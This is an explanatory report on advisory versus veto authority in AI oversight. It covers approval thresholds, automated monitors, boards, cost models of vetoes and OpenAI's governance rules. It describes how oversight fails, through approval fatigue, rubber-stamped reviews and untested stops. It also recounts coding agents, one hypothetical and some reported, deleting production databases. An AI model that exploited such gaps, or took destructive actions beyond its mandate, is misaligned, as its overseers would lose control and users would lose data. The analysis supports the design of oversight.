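# Advisory versus veto authority in AI oversight

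## Flagging, blocking and the five places where AI oversight must choose

AI oversight means checking AI systems, and the companies that build them, to prevent harm. Company committees, outside testing organisations, ordinary users and other software all do some of this checking. They have either advisory or veto authority over a given decision. Advisory authority gives them the right to be heard before the decision is made, but not the power to stop it. Veto authority gives them that power, even when others want to go ahead.

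Advisory authority is the power to flag, and veto authority is the power to block. A flag is a warning, alert or recommendation that leaves the decision with someone else. A block stops an action, or the release of an AI system, unless someone lifts the block. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a flag, or to lift a block.

General talk of "human oversight" tends to blur advisory and veto authority. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something looks wrong. Their examples of intervention range from flagging a case to halting a process, so a person can oversee a system without being able to stop it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that control requires more than the ability to warn, audit or recommend, because somebody must be able to prevent or interrupt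 the action while that can still change the outcome.

A checker can raise a false alarm by objecting to something safe, or miss something unsafe. If the checker is only advisory, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the reader's time and perhaps weakens their trust in the next flag, but if it has veto authority, a false alarm stops the action until someone lifts the block. A miss does the same damage under either arrangement. Advisory authority can also lead to a bad outcome when the checker is right, because the decision-maker can override a correct flag.

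### The steps from advice to veto

Several arrangements lie between pure advice and an absolute veto. They differ in how hard it is to override the checker and in what happens when nobody responds.

| Step | What it does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Records the action for later reading | The action proceeds |
| Alert | Sends a message to a person who could step in | The action proceeds |
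| Recommendation | Advises the decision-maker for or against | The action proceeds as planned |
| Recommendation that requires a written answer | Obliges the decision-maker to give reasons for going ahead | The action waits if the answer is a condition of going ahead; otherwise it proceeds and the gap stays on record |
| Temporary hold | Delays the action for a fixed time | The action proceeds when the time runs out |
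| Block that a named person can lift | Stops the action until that person agrees | The action stays stopped |
| Block that nobody can lift | Stops the action whatever anyone wants | The action stays stopped |

Two rules can give a person the same right to refuse and still produce opposite results when that person does not respond. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978, which Shneiderman (2020) reproduces in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. If the human does not respond, the computer therefore acts at level 6 but not at level 5. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing AI systems that control robots, includes both kinds of rule. Its "approval-required" mode waits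 for a person to confirm, while its "interrupt-enabled" mode lets the robot carry on until a person stops it.

One level further up Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. That may be good enough for a reversible action, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible one as "notification rather than control".

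Ordinary software already contains most of these steps. On GitHub, a service where programmers store and release code, a team's settings determine whether a release can go ahead or fails when nobody responds. A wait timer delays the release by between one minute and 30 days, then stops blocking it, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. If the team requires a reviewer's approval, the job fails after 30 days without it, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, which was written for an older version of the product.

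The number of people who must agree also matters. A team can list up to six reviewers on GitHub, but only one needs to approve a release, so the other five cannot block it just by withholding their approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the opposite rule in rocket launches, where the team polls every station and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

The last step in the table, a block that nobody can lift, is rarer, and less absolute than it sounds. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a lock for stored files that has two modes. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that in governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode no user can delete the file or shorten the lock period, including the account's root user, who otherwise has full powers. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the entire account. But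 the lock ends on its expiry date, and it protects only one version of a file, so people can still add newer ones. A block that nobody can lift always has some such limit, in time or in scope, that a determined person will look for.

Written answers sit in the middle of the table and work differently from everything above and below them. Under the record-keeping that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the name of anyone who overrides a warning goes on the page, and a later review treats a warning ignored without written reasons as a fault in itself. The record does not stop the action. It makes the override personally expensive, which may or may not be enough. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the idea.)

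Shneiderman reproduces the ten-level scale mainly to criticize it. He argues that a single line from human control to automation makes designers think they must trade one for the other, when a good design can have plenty of both. The table deserves similar caution because it ranks formal powers, not how well they work in practice. An alert that a competent person reads may well prevent more harm than a block whose operator has stopped paying attention.

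### Five layers

In AI the choice between flagging and blocking comes up in five places, each with its own pace.

- A safety board, which is a standing committee inside or beside a company, oversees the safety of the company's AI systems as a whole and usually has months to form a view.
- In a go/no-go review, people inside the company decide over some weeks whether a particular model may go into public or internal use.
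- Red teams (people or programs that try to make a system fail or do harm) and outside evaluators (organisations that test a company's models and are not part of it) examine a model's behaviour over days or weeks.
- In human-in-the-loop review a person approves or checks what an AI system is about to do, often within seconds.
- An automated monitor, which is software and often itself an AI model, checks each action or output in less than a second.

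These times are rough, and the slowest follows from how often boards meet. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that Google planned four meetings a year for an outside council on AI, and that the ethics board of Axon, a police-equipment company, had two official meetings a year. Boards can also meet at short notice, but the paper points out that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if only the company can call such a meeting.

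Another common set of terms classifies oversight by the person's role. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches and steps in for exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. For example, an engineer who receives a monitor's alerts is on the loop, and a board is over it.

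AI agents are a major reason the two fastest layers matter. These programs carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that humans cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring approval at chosen points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the agent may read low-risk data with only a log entry, but it needs fresh approval from the owner for payments, deletions and the deployment of new software. A single agent can therefore work under the first step in the table for one command and close to the last step for the next.

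### Formal and effective authority

Suppose a company hires a reviewer and sets up its software so that no agent can act until she clicks "approve". She may refuse any request for any reason. She receives two thousand requests in an eight-hour day, which leaves about fourteen seconds for each, and over a year she approves every one.

On paper she can veto everything, but it is hard to tell whether she has any power in practice. She may have stopped reading the requests in February, every request may have been safe, or the engineers may have kept dangerous requests from her because they knew she could refuse. An approval rate of 100 per cent is consistent with all three. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a stop nobody has ever used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". To find out whether she would refuse an unsafe request, somebody has to give her one and see what she does.

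The economists Aghion and Tirole gave the distinction its standard form in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority, which this report calls effective authority, is control over what actually gets decided. In their account, a superior who could overrule a subordinate will often rubber-stamp the proposal because the subordinate knows more and their aims do not differ too much. Overload and urgency also make rubber-stamping more likely. The reviewer with fourteen seconds faces both, and even if she is diligent, approving may be her best choice given what she knows.

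In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add a psychological explanation for the same outcome. Users of agents face repeated prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve, a decline known as approval fatigue. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it supports the mechanism better than any particular rate of decline.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions the reviewer must meet for her veto to be effective. She needs causal power, meaning an available action that would avert the risk, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and know what to do about it. She also needs enough self-control to stay attentive and follow through, and she must want to reduce the risk. The approval button supplies only causal power, and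 only if it works. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that appear to influence a system but do not, such as a broken stop button.

People can override a working control without realizing it. Amazon's governance-mode lock requires an explicit bypass instruction to delete a protected file, but the company's web console includes that instruction by default. A user with permission to bypass the lock can therefore delete the file there, possibly without noticing the lock.

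People can also have more influence than their formal authority suggests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a well-informed subordinate has no right to decide but still gets his way most of the time. Schuett and colleagues note that members of a purely advisory board can publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to leave. A company that fears any of this may treat the board's advice as binding.

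### One database, followed through the layers

The rest of this discussion uses a hypothetical case. A company builds a coding agent to maintain its customers' software. The agent needs to delete things because old test data piles up. An engineer asks it to clear out an unused test database, but a mistake in a settings file directs it to the production database, which holds the customers' live records.

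Months before the disaster, the safety board discussed whether agents should have any rights over live data. If the board is only advisory, the chief executive can go ahead despite its recommendation against it. A board with a veto can keep the password from the agent, which closes this route to the disaster but also prevents any useful work that needed the password.

The red team then tests the version that the company plans to sell. It plants misleading settings files and runs 200 trials, and in three of them the agent deletes the wrong database. People at the go/no-go review must decide whether three failures in 200 are a reason to hold a product with a promised delivery date. If the red team can only flag the problem, the reviewers weigh its report against that date. If it can block the release, all customers must wait for a repair and a second round of tests, even those whose settings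 files are correct.

Suppose the release goes ahead. On the afternoon in question, the agent shows the engineer its plan, "remove the unused test database", and she approves it because that is what she asked for. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes how someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. A prompt that displayed the command itself, including the name of the production database, would have given her a few seconds to notice the error.

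The automated monitor comes last. It compares the command with a list of production addresses and finds a match. If the monitor can only flag, an alert appears on somebody's screen while the deletion runs, and there may be very little time to read it. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was responsible for those deletions. If the monitor can block, it stops the command and the data survives. But if the list is out of date and the database was disused, the engineer loses a few minutes, or a whole night's work if she had left the agent running and gone home.

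A flag therefore fails for different reasons at different levels. When it concerns a single command, a person may not see it before the action finishes. The chief executive had months to read the board's recommendation, so if he set it aside, money or a deadline is a more likely reason than lack of time. How much a block disrupts also depends on the level, since the board's veto rules out a whole class of work while the monitor's stops one command. Precautions elsewhere change both considerations. If a backup copy is under a compliance-mode lock, the wrong deletion causes only an outage and the loss of some recent data, so a missed warning does much less damage.

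Two questions apply to every layer. The first is when advice is ignored, whether because nobody read it, it came too late, or someone read it and went ahead anyway. The second is how much a veto delays safe releases, how many harmless actions it refuses, and how much attention it takes from the people who must decide when to lift it.

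## What formal models predict about advice and vetoes

An example with invented figures connects the two questions. Suppose that 5 per cent of the releases a company proposes are unsafe, and that a reviewer objects to 80 per cent of the unsafe ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. If she can only advise, the decision-maker heeds 70 per cent of her correct objections and 20 per cent of her mistaken ones, because his own knowledge of the models lets him partly tell the two apart. Let H be the harm from an unsafe release and D the loss from holding back a safe one.

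### Where a veto starts to pay

Out of 1,000 proposed releases, 950 are safe and 50 are unsafe. The reviewer objects to 95 of the safe releases and 40 of the unsafe ones, missing the other ten unsafe ones. If she has a veto, she blocks all 135 releases she objects to. If she can only advise, the decision-maker overrides 76 of her 95 wrong objections and 12 of her 40 right ones, allowing 76 safe releases and 12 unsafe ones that a veto would have blocked.

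| Arrangement | Unsafe releases that go out | Safe releases held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 0 | 50H |
| Advisory reviewer | 22 | 19 | 22H + 19D |
| Reviewer with a veto | 10 | 95 | 10H + 95D |

The veto stops 12 more unsafe releases and holds back 76 more safe ones. It is the better arrangement when 12H exceeds 76D, which means that an unsafe release must cost more than about 6.3 times as much as a wrongly held one. For a single release, the same condition reads:

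0.05 × 0.8 × 0.3 × H > 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.8 × D

The left side is the expected harm from overriding a correct objection, and the right side is the expected delay avoided by overriding a mistaken one. The ten misses have the same effect under both arrangements, so they drop out. The comparison then depends only on the decision-maker's overrides. He makes 6.3 good overrides for every bad one, and a veto would prevent all of them.

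The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Extra unsafe releases a veto stops | Extra safe releases it holds back | The veto wins when H/D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 76 | 6.3 |
| Only 1% of releases are unsafe | 2.4 | 79 | 33 |
| The reviewer objects to 2% of safe releases | 12 | 15 | 1.3 |
| The decision-maker heeds 95% of right objections | 2 | 76 | 38 |
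| He heeds 30% of right and 5% of wrong ones | 28 | 90 | 3.2 |
| He ignores every objection | 40 | 95 | 2.4 |

The rarity of danger matters most at the fastest layer. If one command in 10,000 is destructive and an automated monitor makes errors at the same rates as the reviewer, the break-even ratio rises to about 3,300. Losing a customer's live database may well be more than 3,300 times as bad as delaying an engineer by five minutes, but losing a scratch file is not.

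### Irreversible harm and a decision-maker who wants to release

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, so the loss from an unsafe release (H) might be only three times the loss from a wrongly held one (D). The total loss per thousand releases is then 85D with advice and 125D with a veto. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and the company can't withdraw the model. If H is 100D in that case, the total loss is 2,219D with advice and 1,095D with a veto. D stays small because a held release can usually go out a month later.

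Even then, 1,000D of the veto's 1,095D loss comes from the ten unsafe releases that the reviewer missed, which more authority would not prevent. Raising her detection rate from 80 to 90 per cent would reduce the loss by another 500D, over five times the loss from all her false alarms.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement that suits reversible decisions. The subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the superior may stop the project later at some loss to herself, so she intervenes only when letting it continue would bring a larger loss. This may be easy and sensible for a model on the company's own servers, but a right to stop later is useless once the weights are published.

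Of the reviewer's 135 objections, 40 are right, so a decision-maker with no knowledge of his own should accept her objections whenever 40H exceeds 95D, or H is above 2.4D. If his bonus depends on the launch date, and this biases him to feel a delay at three times its true cost, he will accept them only when H is above 7.1D. When H is between 2.4D and 7.1D, he overrides every objection when he should accept them, and a veto corrects this throughout the range. The result is the same if he counts only a third of the harm because the rest falls on people outside the company.

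However biased the decision-maker is, a veto loses money when the harm at stake is below 2.4D, because the reviewer's false alarms then cost more than the harm she prevents. This threshold would be lower only if he overrode correct objections more readily than wrong ones, which could happen if the most dangerous models are also the most lucrative.

### Several vetoes at once

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of arranging fallible judges. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two levels. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can approve a project, so one that the first firm rejects can still be approved by the second. If the judges are equally good in both arrangements, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. An organisation in which any one unit can veto a project makes the same decisions as the hierarchy, though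 its coordination costs may differ.

If five reviewers each have a veto and their errors are independent, the probability that a release survives is the product of their individual approval probabilities. With the same error rates as before, each reviewer approves 90 per cent of safe releases and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. A safe release therefore survives all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the reviewers stop 41 per cent of safe releases. An unsafe release survives with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

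Each extra veto adds less benefit than the one before. The first is better than no review when H is above 2.4D. Adding a second is worthwhile when H is above about 11D, a third above 48D, a fourth above 216D and a fifth above 974D. The first four reviewers stop nearly all unsafe releases, so most of the releases left for the fifth to hold up are safe.

Requiring more than one objection works far better. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how many approvals a committee should require. A majority is best when members are as likely to pass a bad project as to reject a good one and the average project is worth nothing. A stricter rule is better when bad projects outweigh good ones and members are more likely to make the first error than the second. For the five reviewers here, their formulas and some arithmetic give the following results.

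| Rule | Safe releases held back | Unsafe releases let through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with a veto | 10% | 20% |
| Five reviewers, one objection blocks | 41% | 0.03% |
| Five reviewers, two objections block | 8.1% | 0.67% |
| Five reviewers, three objections block | 0.86% | 5.8% |

Requiring two objections from a panel of five gives lower rates of both types of error than a single reviewer does. The majority rule is best until H reaches 27D, and the two-objection rule is best between 27D and 974D. One member should be able to stop a release alone only when H is above 974D. A launch team that lets any station stop a launch by saying "no-go" implicitly treats an explosion as extremely harmful, which is probably correct for a rocket.

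The 0.03 per cent figure is unreliable, however. Suppose that one unsafe release in ten has a flaw that none of the five reviewers can detect, perhaps because they all read the same test report. If each reviewer catches eight-ninths of the other unsafe releases, her overall detection rate is still 80 per cent, but the five together now let through 10 per cent of unsafe releases, over 300 times the original figure. Adding more reviewers cannot bring that below 10 per cent. Shared errors can also reduce the proportion of safe releases held back, but by a much smaller factor. If all five always agreed, they would hold back 10 per cent of safe releases instead of 41, and let through 20 per cent of unsafe ones instead of 0.03.

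Reviewers also respond to one another. In the 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz let each judge choose how strict to be, and found that members of a hierarchy set a lower bar for approval than members of a polyarchy. They may do so because each knows that somebody else checks the same project. If five reviewers each relaxed to catching 65 per cent of unsafe releases and objecting to 5 per cent of safe ones, together they would hold back 23 per cent of safe releases and let through 0.5 per cent of unsafe ones.

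The AI industry as a whole looks more like the polyarchy. If five rival companies each consider the same dangerous release, and each has an independent reviewer who would veto it 80 per cent of the time, at least one company releases it 67 per cent of the time.

### When the team knows more than the board

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer sees the evidence herself. But a board usually depends on the development team for its evidence, and that team built the model, knows far more about it and wants to release it.

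Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when a better-informed party advises someone whose interests differ. They proved that in equilibrium the adviser in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth.

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the board chooses safeguards to match, so that a risk of 0.6 calls for safeguards of 0.6. The team knows the risk and always wants safeguards 0.1 lighter than the board does. If the board took reports at face value, a team with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. The board would expect this and add 0.1, the team would then report 0.4, and so on until the board could learn nothing from the reports.

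The team can still credibly report risk in broad categories. It says "low" when the risk is under 0.7 and "high" when it is over. The board responds by setting safeguards to the average risk in each range, 0.35 or 0.85. A team whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so no team on either side of 0.7 gains by lying. But "low" covers 70 per cent of all models, including some fairly dangerous ones. If the team wanted safeguards lighter by 0.25 or more, even these two categories would not be credible.

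The board might do better to let the team choose. If the board's loss is the average squared gap between the safeguards and the risk, it is 0.083 when the board decides without listening, 0.031 when it listens and then decides, and 0.010 when the team decides. The team's choice is off by a constant 0.1 but uses everything the team knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a superior gains by handing over the decision as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A team that needs approval has reason to shape its proposals around what the board will accept, so the proposals reveal less of what the team knows.

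That result is the hardest in this literature to reconcile with giving boards vetoes, but it applies best to decisions of degree, such as how strong a safeguard should be. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows that the result changes when there are only two possible answers, as in a go/no-go review. When the board has no evidence of its own, listening to a mildly biased team leads to the same outcome as handing it the decision, because the board follows every recommendation. When the bias is large, keeping the decision is strictly better.

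In their model, a board can have good reasons never to use its veto. Suppose, as before, that 5 per cent of AI models are unsafe, that releasing an unsafe one does 19 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, and that the team gains twice as much from a safe release as the board does. If the board could see the team's evidence, it would release 25 per cent of the unsafe models and 75 per cent of the safe ones. The team recommends releasing 44 per cent of the unsafe models and 89 per cent of the safe ones. The board should still approve every recommendation, because the recommended releases are worth having on average and it cannot tell which ones are unsafe.

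If the harm is twice as large and the team gains more than four times as much as the board from a safe release, the team's recommendation is too weak to justify any release, and the board should refuse them all. The veto is then worth having, which agrees with Dessein's exception for extreme conflict. The team also does badly in this case, and Garfagnini and colleagues show that an adviser this biased would gain by committing to a smaller bias, for example by giving up part of a launch bonus.

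Garfagnini and colleagues find that a board with its own evidence, perhaps from red-teaming, does best to hear the team's recommendation and keep the final say. This beats a rule under which both must agree, because a team that knows the board must also approve can be less careful with its own vote. The board does better still if it can commit to a decision rule before it sees its evidence, which is one argument for fixing release criteria in advance. All these results measure success by the goals of whoever has the final say, so they don't support leaving the final say with an executive who counts only a third of the harm.

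*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* directly challenges Dessein's result, arguing that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if enough of the poor projects that the team would otherwise have carried out are never proposed because the board could veto them.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the team must work to find out which projects are any good, and deterrence weakens its incentive to do so. The team keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what the team gains from getting its way and E is the chance that the superior learns enough to choose for herself. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the team's reward for investigating falls by half. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour.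 By that reasoning, a veto over releases that skipped a required test reduces initiative only slightly, but a right to second-guess every design choice may reduce it a lot.

### Arguments for binding power

Rosenbacke and colleagues' case against merely advisory power is strongest for the warnings a reviewer gives when she has a veto but hasn't used it. They argue that a warning has little force if its recipients know that an order will never follow. They point to bank supervisors, who by their account use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest.

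In the cost model, this would change the decision-maker's behaviour. If the threat of a veto led him to heed 95 per cent of right objections and still only 20 per cent of wrong ones, the cost of advice would fall from 22H + 19D to 12H + 19D. That would give almost as much protection as a veto used every time, while holding back 76 fewer safe releases. The argument fails if the threat makes him give way to every objection, because every false alarm would then hold back a safe release.

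Rosenbacke and colleagues' point about untested stops needs qualifying, because a strong veto may go unused for years if teams stop proposing bad releases. They partly allow for this by treating the number of decisions changed after a challenge as more informative than the number of stops. Their cautionary example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

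A veto inside a company is also easier to take back than it looks. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999), a boss cannot formally give away authority and can only promise to ratify a subordinate's decisions. He is tempted to break the promise but keeps it to protect his reputation. A chief executive who promises to respect a safety reviewer's veto faces the same temptation, and it is greatest for the most valuable release, which may be the one that worries the reviewer most.

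In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on the military use of AI research, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) call veto power a missing "governance primitive", or basic building block of oversight. They argue that ethics reviews without the power to refuse can make matters worse, because an institution may think that completing the paperwork fulfils its responsibility. They also argue that those who voluntarily show restraint lose funding to less scrupulous competitors.

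Sahoo and colleagues support their argument with a small model. Responsibility is spread over six actors, each with a 95 per cent chance of coordinating with the next, so the enforceable share is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13 per cent. Competition reduces voluntary restraint to 15 per cent of the maximum. Multiplying the two gives the share of harm that even a perfect ethics review prevents, about 2 per cent. To model a veto, they set enforcement to 100 per cent and restraint to whatever level the veto requires.

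The size of that improvement is therefore an assumption. The model has no false alarms, no reviewers who miss things and no executives who get around a veto. It is more useful on competition, although the paper gives this implication of its equations little emphasis. If an institution adopts full restraint while its rivals stay at 15 per cent, its payoff falls from about 0.13 to −0.3. A veto that binds everyone avoids this problem, but a laboratory that adopts one alone will be under pressure to weaken it.

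Their practical proposals are more cautious than the model. They want narrow triggers set in advance, a right of appeal and a yearly review of every block. In their sample charter for a university committee, a veto requires five of eight votes. If the members judged independently and had the error rates used above, the committee would stop only 0.04 per cent of safe projects and let through 5.6 per cent of unsafe ones, so this veto is much more like a majority vote than one person's power to block a project.

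### How people respond to a veto

Critics of binding vetoes can accept the arithmetic but argue that the reviewer would perform worse if she had a veto. In the cost model, she objects to 80 per cent of unsafe releases as an adviser, and the decision-maker heeds 70 per cent of those objections, so she stops 56 per cent of unsafe releases. If having a veto lowered her detection rate below 56 per cent, more unsafe models would be released than when she only advised.

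A veto could work less well than advice if it changes who gets appointed. A chief executive may tolerate a brilliant, stubborn critic as an adviser but give a veto only to someone milder. If the critic spots 95 per cent of unsafe releases and the milder reviewer 60 per cent, the critic's advice lets through about 17 per thousand and the milder reviewer's veto lets through 20. This seems a serious objection to a veto wherever management fills the post. The objection is weaker if someone else makes the appointment, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accordingly treat the power to fire the supervisor as a test of independence.

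A veto also makes it harder to object. An adviser who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of trouble can simply write that down. With a veto, she must decide whether to stop the launch and take the blame. Suppose she becomes more reluctant and objects to only 60 per cent of unsafe releases and 3 per cent of safe ones. The loss under her veto is now 20H + 28.5D, which is less than under the original advice whenever H is above 4.75D. This threshold is lower than the original 6.3D, so some reluctance strengthens the case for a veto.

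When a reviewer can only approve or block, the main loss is that she no longer mentions her smaller doubts. Garfagnini and colleagues find that a board with its own evidence can learn more from advice in three grades than from a plain yes or no. A reviewer who may flag as well as block can still give the board three grades of advice.

Blame can also make a reviewer block too much, if people blame her for every accident and never for a delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing high-risk patients. If the reviewer's false alarm rate doubles to 20 per cent, a veto beats the original advice only when H is above about 14D.

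The objection with the most theory behind it is that teams will hide information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who lacks the final decision weighs whether to share what he knows early on. He compares the share of his own benefit he can expect if his superior gets her way with his chance of learning enough to get his own way. If the share is 30 per cent and the chance is 60 per cent, he keeps quiet. If he held the decision himself, he would lose nothing by telling her. When their interests are close, the effect can reverse, and having a superior may encourage him to speak.

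A team can also avoid learning what it would rather not report. The coding agent in the earlier example deleted the wrong database in three trials out of 200. A development team that expected any failure to block the release might run 20 trials instead. At the same failure rate, it would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and could then truthfully report a clean result.

Aghion and Tirole point out that even an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful option. A board with a veto, unlike an advisory board, can do the same. It could require a complete log of 200 trials, for example, instead of accepting the team's word that the agent is safe.

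## What company rules let boards and release reviewers do

A company's rules determine whether its board can demand a complete test log or refuse a release without one. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, executives decide on releases. Both also let people outside management step in, but on very different terms.

### A release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. Suppose a new model might be able to break into well-defended computer networks. Staff run automated tests on it and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper testing, such as red-teaming by human experts.

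If the model has crossed the "High" threshold, staff write a second report describing the planned safeguards, how well each one works, and what risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible, which should reduce the harm from false alarms but also encourages members to favor milder measures. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, receives the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.

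OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has only advisory authority. It can't delay a release by withholding its recommendation, because the chief executive may decide without it. As OpenAI puts it, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or his delegate chooses the group's chair, who settles anything the members can't agree on. He or his delegate also appoints the members for one-year terms, which gives those who want a second term some reason to object less often.

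The group does make the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. A model outside the framework goes through none of these steps. Many harmful models will be outside it, because it covers only "severe" harm. OpenAI sets that bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The hypothetical coding agent that deleted the wrong database would therefore probably never reach the group. OpenAI deals with smaller harms through its other safety work.

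Some of the framework's rules are worded as blocks, but the chief executive makes the final decision. For example, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model above the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive, whom this rule is supposed to restrain, also judges whether the company has met it and may accept whatever risk remains.

Above the next threshold, "Critical", a stricter rule requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. After this and a security incident, the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good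 results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while some Astra work continued under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and announced stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI described the delay as expensive but did not mention any order from the board. Management seems to have imposed the pause and decided when to end it.

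The same August post also sets a rule for security alerts during training. If an automated monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is the opposite of the default for releases, which an undecided advisory group does not stop.

OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so a chief executive who overrode the group would find it hard to hide this from staff. The company gives the public its reasoning for a release, but the framework does not require it to disclose that the group objected. These disclosure rules are weaker than requiring a written answer, because the chief executive need not respond to the objection.

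The executives can also change the rules. The group recommends amendments to the framework and the chief executive decides on them, as he does for a release. OpenAI may also require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but they do not require the board's consent.

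The group's advice depends on the evidence it receives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, the group could keep all its formal authority but lose some of the people who tell it what a model can do.

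### From recommending to halting

When OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, so he would have helped review his own decisions. Five of the company's technical and policy leaders also had seats.

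Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. This wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone. In a February 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) attributed the power to the committee without mentioning the board. The Preparedness Framework, published two months later, states that the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and that the board may reverse a decision.

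The wording became much firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial business and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Delaware obtained in return. Under them, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's memorandum with California gives the committee the same power.

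The words about thresholds are the most valuable part because they let the committee act on a danger for which nobody has written a threshold. Without them, executives could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed its tests. Kolter has a wide range of dangers in mind. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he included the effect of chatbots on people's mental health, which the Preparedness Framework does not track.

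Other commitments make the committee more independent. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business, and its chair may not sit on the business's board. He may attend all of that board's meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive. On safety and security questions, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. Only the foundation can appoint or remove them.

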